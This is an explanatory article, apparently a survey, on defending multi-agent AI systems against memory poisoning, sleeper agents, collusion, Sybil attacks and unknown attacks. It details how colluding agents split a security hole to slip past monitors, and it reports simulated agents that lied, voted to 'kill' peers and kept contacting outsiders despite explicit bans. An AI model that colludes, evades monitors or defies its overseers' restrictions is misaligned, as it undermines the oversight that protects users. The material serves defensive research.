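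The forged memo shows why correcting false information is a poor substitute for deleting it. Agents in the DeepSeek town established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no shutdown law existed, and one of them published the finding. Over the next five days, agents still cited the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the finding.

Emergence AI ran each town only once, so these results show what can happen but not how often. It also didn't test an isolation procedure, so the results can't show how much a clean-up would have helped. The company concludes that the surrounding software, not the agents' judgement, should prevent agents from running outside code or saving a stranger's text in their notes. It sells business services built on that idea, although Qubit notes that the data are public.

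### Repairing the shared memory

The most thorough way to clean a memory store is to restore a copy from before the attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* did this before each scenario, resetting every agent to a snapshot of a five-day working week that contained no malicious memories. The experimenters knew when each attack began, but an operator usually has to guess. Suppose the researcher saved a false approval on Monday and the detector flagged it on Friday. Restoring Sunday's copy removes the approval, but also a week of legitimate notes. If the operator wrongly dates the attack to Wednesday and restores Tuesday's copy, the false approval stays in memory.

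Selective deletion keeps more of the honest work but needs better records. Suppose the store holds four notes: the researcher's false approval, a note from the reviewer that the library has passed its security check, one from the coder that the invoice script uses it, and the planner's schedule. Deleting everything the researcher wrote removes only the first. The system can trace the reviewer's and coder's notes to the approval only if it recorded what each agent had read before writing. With that record, it might also wrongly flag the schedule, because the planner may have read the approval without using it, and a log of what an agent read doesn't show what influenced it.

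Yang and colleagues review the path each published defence targets, what it observes, how it intervenes, what it must trust and how the system recovers. They identify two key challenges for these defences. One is path closure, which means blocking an attack's whole route from entry to harm, and the other is recovery. They note that the memory's design determines whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair the records derived from an attack. Relevant design choices include whether agents share a store, how long entries last and whether agents copy them. An operator who plans recovery only after an agent is flagged may therefore find that the necessary records don't exist.

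A rollback also can't undo some harm. If the attacker's library has already copied passwords from the user's machine, restoring the memory and uninstalling the library won't make them secret again, so the user has to change them.

### DynaTrust: lowering trust step by step

The responses so far treat an agent as either flagged or not. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent a trust score that changes with its behaviour. It targets sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger appears and then turn harmful.

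A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another. It passes clearly benign instructions on and refers the rest to a jury of trusted agents with relevant roles. Each juror $j$ estimates the risk and states its confidence $C_j$. Its vote $D_j$ is 1 if its risk estimate exceeds a threshold, such as 0.85, and 0 otherwise. The combined risk is

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\sum_j D_j\,T_j\,C_j}{\sum_j T_j\,C_j}$$

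where $T_j$ is the juror's own trust score. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The system passes or blocks the instruction accordingly, and then updates the sender's trust:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \omega r, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \omega\Psi(1-r), \qquad T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a safe instruction and 0 for an unsafe one, so $\alpha$ grows with safe instructions and $\beta$ with unsafe ones. The factor $\omega$ is larger for critical tasks, and the penalty $\Psi$, which is much greater than 1, makes trust easier to lose than to gain. When an agent's trust falls below a threshold, such as 0.3, DynaTrust creates a replica with the same role but without the old agent's memory, connects it to the same neighbours, and removes all of the old agent's links.

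Suppose $\omega = 1$, $\Psi = 10$, and an agent has a spotless record when it first misbehaves:

| Safe instructions so far | Trust after one unsafe instruction | Unsafe instructions before isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 24 |

This is a problem for a defence against sleepers, because the longer an agent has waited, the more harm it can attempt before DynaTrust isolates it. Li and colleagues write that a single malicious action can trigger a rapid collapse of trust. For the agent with 100 safe instructions, this would happen only if the penalty were above 233, and a single false alarm would then remove an honest agent with the same record. Until the agent is isolated, the jury can still block each unsafe instruction, whatever the sender's score. Counting only the last ten instructions would also help, because with $\Psi = 10$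 any agent would then be isolated after two unsafe instructions, however long its record.

#### The reported results

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on four multi-agent systems that write code. They made some of the coders sleepers and mixed ordinary programming problems with harmful triggers at a ratio of five to one. They report that DynaTrust blocked more than 86% of the malicious behaviour that the underlying model had not already refused. This success rate was on average 41.7% higher than AgentShield's, an earlier defence that distributes the checking among agents. They also report a significantly lower false-positive rate, which they measure as the share of harmless tasks, rather than normal agents, that the system flags.

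The attacks came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, so they may have been easier to recognise than the researcher's polite recommendation of the wrong library. The result doesn't isolate the benefit of gradual trust, because DynaTrust also differs from AgentShield in how it chooses jurors and replaces agents.

In the invoice example, the replica that replaces the researcher could be compromised in the same way. It starts without the old researcher's private memory, but it would still find the false approval in the shared memory and could visit the same web page again. DynaTrust might then isolate it and create another replica with the same problem. The operator should therefore clean the shared memory and block the page before starting the replica.

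### When the flag is wrong

If the detector wrongly flags the coder, isolating it would leave the invoice team with no agent that can install software. A replica could fill the role but would lack the coder's knowledge of the unfinished script. Whether to isolate an agent therefore depends on how likely it is to be compromised, and on how much harm would come from isolating a sound agent or leaving a compromised one in place.

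Suppose that leaving a compromised coder alone does 4 units of harm and isolating an honest one does 1. The operator should then isolate the coder if the probability $p$ that it is compromised exceeds 20%, where $4p = 1-p$. Now suppose the operator can also suspend the coder's right to install software while it keeps writing code, which does 0.25 units of harm if the coder is honest and reduces the harm from 4 to 1 if it is compromised. The operator should now suspend that right once $p$ reaches about 8%, but isolate the coder only above 43%. The milder option lets the operator act on weaker evidence and wait longer before isolating the coder. However, an anomaly score can't be used as $p$ until somebody has checked how often agents with that score turn out to be compromised.

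An attacker can also try to have honest agents removed. In DynaTrust, a sleeper with full trust may serve as a juror and claim full confidence, which gives its vote a weight of 1. Two honest jurors with trust of 0.9 and confidence of 0.5 together weigh 0.9. If only the sleeper votes that an instruction is harmful, the combined risk is 1/1.9, or 53%. If the system blocks anything above 50%, the sender loses trust. Under the settings in the table, a new sender with only four safe instructions would be isolated at once. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports a cruder example from Emergence AI's towns, where agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number.

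Checking every message before delivery leaves less damage to repair, but it slows the team down. Five agents in a complete graph can send 20 messages per round. If three jurors examined each one, a round would need 60 extra model calls, compared with five for the agents' own work. If a small model screened all 20 and cleared 80% of them, as DynaTrust's first stage is meant to do, the round would need only 32 extra calls. A chain of five agents has only four messages to check, but each check delays every agent further down.

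### Measured effects on the team's work

BlindGuard's immediate exclusion of flagged agents reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attacker, but any of its agents could do another's work. The Claude town provides some evidence on withdrawing agents' rights. Its agents decided, without being asked, to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their system instructions. After the researchers removed the ability to make contact, the agents together took a "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages, despite instructions to keep working. No attacker was involved and the town ran only once, but restricting one activity evidently can disrupt the rest of a team's work.

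A fair comparison of graded and immediate responses would use the same detector, attacks and team for both, and count tasks completed as well as attacks stopped. It would also need to include teams in which only one agent can do an essential job, because wrongly excluding an agent does the most harm there. The test should continue for several days after the attack, since a check on the Gemini town the next morning would have missed the attempt to reopen the link.

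## Shared errors, collusion and compromised majorities

A replica that takes over from a compromised agent could be compromised by the same web page, because both run on the same model. Agents that work side by side can also share a weakness, and a majority of them then offers less protection than a majority of the same number of agents without a shared weakness.

Suppose that an attack compromises any one agent with a probability of 20%. If five agents respond independently, the probability that it captures at least three is

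$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.058$$

or 5.8%. If the five are identical copies that respond alike, the attack compromises either all of them or none, so it captures the majority 20% of the time. Adding copies doesn't help. With 25 independent agents the probability falls to about 0.04%, but with 25 copies it is still 20%.

Real agents are probably somewhere in between. If the agents respond alike to half of all attacks and independently to the other half, an attack captures a majority of five 12.9% of the time. With 25 agents this falls to 10%, and adding more cannot lower it further, because all the agents still respond alike to half of the attacks.

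### How much the errors of different models overlap

Most evidence on this overlap comes from unintentional errors on ordinary questions, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that erred independently would probably agree more often than these random baselines.

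Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard. In the regression, agreement is about 13 points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

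$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 = 65.3\%$ of them. If they agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.31.

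Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version. Protocols in which agents score one another's answers could suffer from this bias, because an evaluator may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

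Two studies from 2026 convert the overlap into a number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. If additional judges were equally correlated, no panel could exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

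The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of them, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. The judges picked the better of two responses, and the table covers the 400 pairs that every judge assessed.

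| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

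The three leading models come from different companies, yet they count as only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate in the table. Hossain and colleagues warn that this effective number of judges does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

The average correlation between agents also doesn't determine how often an attack captures a majority. Suppose each of five agents falls for an attack 20% of the time, and the average correlation between them is 0.3. If all five respond alike to 30% of attacks and independently to the rest, an attack captures a majority 10.1% of the time. If three of the five are identical copies and the other two are independent, the average correlation over the ten pairs is also 0.3, but an attack captures a majority whenever it compromises the copies, which is 20% of the time. An operator needs to know which agents fail together as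 well as the average correlation.

### Collusion and false accusations

Agents that share a weakness can decide a vote without coordinating. Colluding agents also pursue a common aim and support each other. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two compromised agents exchange a message that follows the protocol and looks benign to a monitor but carries a hidden payload. When the two later agree, the vote counts one opinion as two. Colluders may not need to communicate, since an attacker can give them the same instructions in advance.

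In an accusation vote, coordination helps compromised agents most when the honest agents disagree. Suppose the researcher and the reviewer in the invoice team are compromised. The planner accuses the researcher, the coder accuses the reviewer, and the reporter accuses nobody. If the two compromised agents accuse different honest agents, four agents tie with one accusation each. If both accuse the coder, it has two accusations and no other agent has more than one, so a rule that isolates the most-accused agent isolates the coder.

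This also affects the next vote, because the compromised agents now make up two of the remaining four. If they get another honest agent removed, they will hold two of three votes without the attacker compromising any more agents. Replacing an isolated agent instead of removing it would prevent this shift, provided the replacement is not compromised.

Requiring a minimum number of accusations before isolating an agent would protect the coder. With two colluders, the minimum has to be three, so the honest agents can isolate the researcher only if all three accuse it. The colluders can still get a third accusation by persuading an honest agent with planted evidence. Vouching for each other helps the colluders most once they outnumber the honest agents.

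### An AI doctor and its colluding assistants

*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested whether assistants telling the same story could mislead an AI doctor. In the main experiment, the doctor answered 50 medication questions, and four assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague "updated protocols". In one example, the reference answer for chronic high blood pressure was lisinopril, but the assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the doctor prescribed it.

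| Doctor | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Programmed to accept the assistants' consensus | 100% |
| Told to respect the majority | 98% |
| Given no instruction about the majority | 98% |
| Told to respect the majority, with a verifier | 0% |

The verifier was an additional agent that took no part in the assistants' discussion. It compared the doctor's prescription with the guideline answer and corrected the prescription if the two differed, which raised accuracy to 100%.

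The attack results are hard to interpret. The first doctor failed because its program made it follow the consensus. For the others, any difference from the reference answer counted as a successful attack, even a small difference in dose. The doctor without instructions about the majority often named the right medicine, and the results include no run without an attack, so it is unclear how often it would have failed by this standard anyway. In a preliminary test with one question, this doctor failed with only two hostile assistants, while the one told to respect the majority didn't. This suggests that pressure was not the main cause of errors by the doctor without those instructions.

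Bashir and colleagues also conclude that coordinated assistants are more dangerous than uncoordinated ones, but they report no figures for assistants that recommended different wrong treatments. Every assistant was hostile, so the experiment doesn't show whether one honest assistant would have helped the doctor.

The verifier was bound to score perfectly because it relied on the same reference answers that the experimenters used for scoring. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the verifier as a proof of concept. The experiment shows that a system can override a false consensus if it gives priority to a correct reference. In a hospital, the verifier would first have to find the guideline that applies to a particular patient, and that step could fail.

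### When an attacker can add members

The calculations so far assume a fixed group. In an open system, such as a network where different companies' agents can join, an attacker can register more agents instead of compromising existing ones, which is called a Sybil attack. With 100 honest members, 50 added agents are enough to break the 3f+1 condition for agreement with unsigned messages, and 101 form a majority.

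A closed system can have the same problem if its agents can create other agents. Suppose the compromised researcher starts four helpers that read the same malicious page. The invoice team now has nine members, five of them compromised, although the attacker reached only one of the original five. Yang and colleagues therefore consider a claim such as "safe with up to a third of agents compromised" incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member and how new agents inherit trust. For example, helpers could share the vote of the agent that created them, so the researcher and its four helpers would together have one vote in five.

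New identities also weaken trust scores. In one version of the trust-adaptive defence by Abedini and colleagues, every agent starts with a score of 0.5. An attacker whose score has fallen below 0.5 could reset it by leaving and returning under a new name. Starting newcomers at zero would prevent this, but honest newcomers would then have no influence until they had earned it.

An operator of an open system could give one vote to each verified company, or charge for each identity. The attacker's share of the votes is then limited by how many company registrations it can obtain or how many fees it can pay. An honest majority therefore depends on the admission system, and an attacker that controls admission can create its own majority.

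### Different models and separate sources

Using several model families replaces the assumption that most agents are honest with the assumption that an attack which works on one family will usually fail on most of the others. Suppose that two of the five agents run on one family, two on another and one on a third. Suppose also that the attack works on each family 20% of the time, independently of the others, and that agents on the same family respond alike. The attack compromises a majority if it works on at least two families, which has a probability of $3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3$, or 10.4%. Three agents, one from each family, would have the same risk, so the two extra agents do not reduce it.

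Measurements give only limited support for the assumption that models from different families make independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models, so mixing models of different capability added more independence than mixing companies. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed group also had the most accurate majority, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

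But a model that makes different mistakes may also be easier to compromise. Suppose an attack works on a strong model 10% of the time and on each of two weaker models 40% of the time. If three copies of the strong model always fail together, they lose their majority 10% of the time. If the strong model and the two weaker ones fail independently, they lose it 20.8% of the time, so diversity roughly doubles the risk in this example.

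Separate sources of evidence can help even if the models are identical. Suppose five copies of a model each read a different page about the invoice library, the attacker has an independent 20% chance of controlling each page, and every malicious page compromises the copy that reads it. The risk of a compromised majority is then back to 5.8%.

Giving agents separate sources assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources and that the sources don't copy one another. Five reviews that repeat one press release count as one source. The studies of correlated errors gave every judge the same material, so they can't show how much separate sources would help. Agents should record their answers before they exchange findings or read a shared memory, because after that their evidence is no longer separate.

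### A verifier outside the vote

A trusted verifier doesn't need an honest majority, but the operator has to assume that the verifier is right about what it checks and that the attacker can't alter the verifier or the reference it checks against. The verifier may share the agents' weakness if it is another language model, but might not if it applies fixed rules in ordinary code.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this idea with 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safety check should have blocked. The rules were 174 text patterns, and four language models served as judges. If two checks fail independently, the share of dangerous actions that both miss should be the product of their separate miss rates. Yang expresses the result as a number of equivalent layers:

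$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share that both checks miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent checks score 2, and two equally accurate checks that always fail together score 1.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
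| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

In these figures, a referral to a human counts as a catch. When Yang counted referrals as misses, the rules combined with any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, and any two judges together were worth 1.22 to 1.44. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

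The rules are a useful second check because their misses overlap so little with the judges', but the statistical uncertainty was too large for Yang to claim proof that the two sets of misses are independent. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two sets of actions on which the developers had tuned or patched them, but 53% in the third set, which included cloud services that the rules weren't written for. None of the actions came from an attacker who was adapting to the checks, and Yang notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

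### Letting a minority correct the answer

If a vote uses only the final answers, a compromised majority that agrees on one wrong answer will win it. More generally, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Consensus Trap* that no rule that treats all agents and all answers alike can protect against both a compromised minority and a compromised majority. Suppose that three honest agents answer A and two compromised ones answer B. A rule that protects against a compromised minority must choose A more than half the time. If two honest agents answer A and three compromised ones answer B, the pattern is the same with the letters swapped, so the rule must choose B, the wrong answer, more than half the time.

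Their alternative lets the agents write an answer together. Each agent in turn reads the unfinished text and adds at most 100 tokens, so an honest agent can point out an error before the others finish the argument. The group writes five such answers, and a vote decides among them.

Their analysis replaces the honest majority with a condition on how much each turn changes the text. Let $R$ be the least that an honest turn is expected to reduce the error, and $D$ the most that a compromised turn is expected to increase it. On average the text improves if the share of compromised agents is below

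$$\frac{R}{R+D}$$

If honest turns are three times as effective as compromised ones, the limit is 75%, so two honest agents could outweigh three compromised ones. In a test on 32 questions, two honest turns improved the text more, on average, than three compromised turns damaged it, but only 57% of complete rounds ended with an improvement.

Liu, Du and colleagues ran the main experiments on five models and six sets of problems in mathematics and logic. The compromised agents received either a confident suggestion that a wrong answer was correct or a command to choose it. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 30 combinations of model and problem set.

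| Compromised agents of five | Suggestion, plain vote | Suggestion, shared writing | Command, plain vote | Command, shared writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| 3 | 46% | 74% | 13% | 42% |
| 4 | 35% | 57% | 8% | 17% |

Shared writing helped a great deal when most agents were compromised. But when two of the five agents had received the command, it did worse than a plain vote in 27 of the 30 combinations, by 11 points on average. Each shared answer can contain text from all five agents, whereas in a plain vote the three honest agents never read what the compromised ones write.

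The operator therefore has to judge how likely a compromised majority is. If either two or three agents are compromised, shared writing is more accurate on average when the probability of three is above about 27%. With five independent agents, each with a 20% chance of being compromised, three compromised agents are a quarter as likely as two. The probability of three is then 20%, so the plain vote is more accurate on average. A weakness common to several agents could raise that probability above 27%.

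The compromised agents in these experiments followed a fixed instruction, and the problems had answers that an honest agent could check by reasoning. An attacker could instead insert false corrections that look as convincing as real ones. In the invoice example, an honest agent could write that nobody has confirmed the security team's approval, but it couldn't show by reasoning alone that the library is malicious. If all five agents fall for the attack, as identical copies would, no honest agent is left to write the correction.

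## Detection when the attack is not known in advance

Before an operator can judge whether a detector will catch an unknown attack, they have to decide what is unknown about it. Suppose the invoice team has a detector that reliably catches the web page from the example, with its hidden instruction to recommend the attacker's library. The next attack could be new in four ways:

1. **New wording.** The page contains the same instruction in different words or in another language.
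2. **New route.** The instruction arrives in the description of a tool instead of on a web page.
3. **New goal.** The page tells the researcher to send the invoices to an outside address.
4. **Adaptation.** The attacker knows how the detector works and rewrites the page until it no longer raises an alarm.

An attack counts as a different kind of attack only if it uses a new route or pursues a new goal, since an attacker who adapts may still use a familiar kind.

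New wording alone can defeat a detector. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested two classifiers that scan text for injected instructions. ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless English texts, but 75% of harmless Arabic texts and 98% of harmless Kurdish texts. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 raised no false alarms but caught only about 1% of the attacks in each language. Attackers who know the defence and adapt to it are a greater threat. Rassul and Rashid cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attackers bypassed all 12 systems with over 90% success.

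### Information the defences had in advance

Every attack route and goal was new to detectors trained only on normal data, such as BlindGuard and SAIGuard. But researchers often gave a defence other information about the attack. The table includes AgentShield, which sets traps for compromised agents, and two other recent systems. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise unusual runs of a multi-agent system. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built an environment for testing the same defences against different attacks.

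| Defence | What was new in the test | What the defence had in advance |
|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | Route and goal | The number of attackers |
| SAIGuard | Route and goal | Normal runs only |
| AcMAS | Unclear | Attack examples for setting the cut-off |
| AgentXposed | Two of the four hidden attacks | A prompt that closely described the other two |
| POIROT | The kind of fault | The number of culprits |
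| Trust-adaptive defence | One fixed form of adaptation | Questions with known answers |
| LumiMAS | Only the individual runs | Attacks of the same kind for setting the cut-off |
| AgentShield | Wording and adaptation | Lists of approved values |
| ORBIT's monitor | The kind of attack | Optionally, a description of the attack |

Knowing the number of attackers helps detection. BlindGuard always flags three agents, so it would raise three false alarms in a team without an attacker.

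Tuning a detector's cut-off on examples of the attack helps it in a way that is not available to an operator facing an unknown attack. Solomon and colleagues trained LumiMAS only on normal runs, but they chose its cut-off using a set of runs in which half contained the failure they were about to test.

### One monitor against two attacks

ORBIT comes closer to testing detection of a new kind of attack, because its monitor used the same cut-off against two different attacks. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents fixed bugs in real open-source projects. In one condition, a compromised agent also tried to slip a security hole into the code. In the other, two colluding agents each contributed half of a security hole.

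The monitor, a smaller model called GPT-5 Nano, scored each message and tool call for suspiciousness from 0 to 1 and blocked those that scored at least 0.5. It saw only the item it was scoring. A second defence, the guardian, worked the same way but also read the agent's earlier messages. The table gives attack success rates over 50 tasks per condition.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
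|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security warning in the agents' prompts | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Second model that summarises all tool output | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian were very effective against the single agent, but no defence measurably reduced collusion. In one collusion attack, the first agent moves the code that opens files into a helper function and leaves out the safety check, with a comment that the caller handles it. The second agent then calls the helper without making the check. Each change looks harmless on its own, but together they let an outsider read restricted files. The guardian failed to detect the combination because it kept a separate history for each agent.

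Three of the four defences can also receive a description of the attack type. Hagag and colleagues publish such descriptions for prompt injection and for compromised agents, but not for collusion. If the monitor ran with these descriptions, the lack of one for collusion could explain part of the gap. That lack may not have mattered much, though, because the description of a compromised agent covers messages that manipulate other agents and doesn't mention security holes in code. Each defence that accepts a description also has a generic version, and only the generic version is suitable for testing unknown attacks.

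The attacks followed fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the defences look better than they are.

### Why normal data alone are not enough

Learning from normal data and then recognising something else is known as out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learning method can guarantee success at this. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they call detection learnable if some method $A$ satisfies

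$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ normal examples, $A(S)$ is the detector the method builds from them, and $D$ is one combination of normal data and attacks. $R_D$ is a detector's error on that combination, and the second term is the lowest error any permitted detector $h$ could achieve. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ must shrink to zero as $n$ grows and hold for every combination $D$ that could occur.

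Fang and colleagues prove that no method can meet this standard if any combination of normal data and attacks could occur, including those where the two overlap. For example, suppose each message is a single number, normal messages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all messages come from an attacker.

- If the attacker's messages lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors.
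- If they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the best detector flags that range. It then wrongly flags a fifth of the normal messages, for an error of 10%, whereas accepting the range would give an error of 50%.

The normal messages are the same in both cases, so training produces the same detector. If it flags the range from 0.4 to 0.6, its error is 10 points above the minimum in the first case, and if it accepts the range, its error is 40 points above the minimum in the second. If it flags only part of the range, its error is still at least 8 points above the minimum in one of the cases. More normal data wouldn't help.

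Ruling out overlap doesn't fully solve the problem, because any finite sample has gaps that could contain either normal messages it missed or the attacker's messages. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a standard type, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A fixed list of libraries would meet this condition, but embeddings don't in the mathematical model, which treats their values as continuous.

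*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the standard by letting the number of examples needed vary from case to case. It shows that having no overlap between normal data and attacks is still not enough, but having a minimum distance between them is. Suppose every attack is more than 0.3 away from any possible normal message. If the sample contains a normal message at 0.5, the detector can safely accept everything from 0.2 to 0.8. It flags any message more than 0.3 away from every normal example in the sample, so it never misses an attack, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample fills in the normal range.

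If the operator also knows a maximum size for the normal range, they can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results by replacing the minimum distance with a limit on how abruptly the density of the normal data or of the attacks can change.

BlindGuard's assumption about attacked agents is close to the minimum-distance condition, but an attacker has no reason to stay far from honest agents. Distance also depends on what the detector measures. The attacker's recommendation and an honest one probably have similar embeddings, while a record of installed packages clearly distinguishes a library on an approved list from one that isn't.

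These theorems limit what a method can guarantee, but they don't imply that a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Unusual work and hostile work

In these theorems, the normal data also stay the same after training. The LumiMAS experiments include cases in which they changed.

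LumiMAS records data on every agent during a run, including how long it takes, how many tokens it uses and what it writes. Like SAIGuard, it learns to reconstruct normal data and flags what it reconstructs poorly. It trains on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. The table gives results on agents using GPT-4o-mini, for the version that combines text with measures such as running time.

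| Failure | Failed runs caught | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page | 94% | 6% |
| Direct prompt injection, three attacks | 84% | 24% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| Hallucinations | 65% | 12% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% |

The malicious page led agents through one deceptive link after another, which made the run visibly longer. Poisoned memory changed what the agents wrote without necessarily changing how they worked, and the combined detector did worse than chance. A version that used only text caught 71% of these runs and wrongly flagged 28% of normal ones. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's goal can't tell which version to use.

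Solomon and colleagues then changed a travel-planning application without attacking it. Rewording one agent's description raised the share of normal runs wrongly flagged only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a tool for checking the weather raised it to 89%. Precision fell to 50%, which is no better than chance when half of the runs contain an attack.

Retraining is quick, but the operator first has to collect normal runs that use the new tool and make sure none contains an attack. Until then, the detector is of little use, even though the new tool may bring in a new attack during that time.

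A flag also doesn't show whether anyone intended harm. In LumiMAS, a language model reads each flagged run and assigns it to one of six categories, including three kinds of attack. The model tended to label attacks as hallucinations, even though its prompt described each kind of attack. Solomon and colleagues think this happens because a manipulated agent's output no longer matches its input, which is also true of hallucinations. In the invoice example, an operator who believed that the researcher had hallucinated the recommendation might run the task again with the false approval still in the shared memory.

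### How many flags are correct

Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised and that the false-positive rate is 5%. If the detector catches 80% of the compromised agents, it raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 8 of about 58 flags are correct, or 14%. In general, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of agents that are compromised, $d$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the false-positive rate. To make half of the flags correct in this example, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

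LumiMAS is far from this level. Averaged over the failures it was tested on, it caught 77% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. If 1% of 1,000 runs had failed, about 8 of 272 flags would be correct, or 3%. The language model that labels flagged runs can also dismiss them as benign. This cut the false-positive rate by about 60%, which would still leave more than 100 false alarms in the 1,000-run example.

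Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely during a task. ORBIT's monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of normal tasks. If each task involved 30 independent checks, a false alarm rate of 1.1% per check would produce this figure.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does in response. The monitor's false blocks didn't measurably reduce the number of bugs fixed, because the agents tried another approach. Isolating an agent in 28% of tasks would probably have done much more damage. When Hagag and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, false blocks fell from 27 to 3, while the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%. That is still far below the 72% without a defence, although they write that the change forfeits most of the security gain.

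### Decoys

Some defences watch for specific actions that only a compromised agent should take, rather than modelling normal behaviour. AgentShield adds three fake tools to an agent's real ones, including `export_all_user_data` and `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. No legitimate task needs them, so a call to one suggests a compromise, however the attack was worded or delivered. AgentShield also plants fake credentials, such as passwords, and checks the values in tool calls against lists of approved values, such as known bank accounts.

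Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on single agents, not teams. They ran 512 attacks on each model, using instructions hidden in the data that the agents' tools returned.

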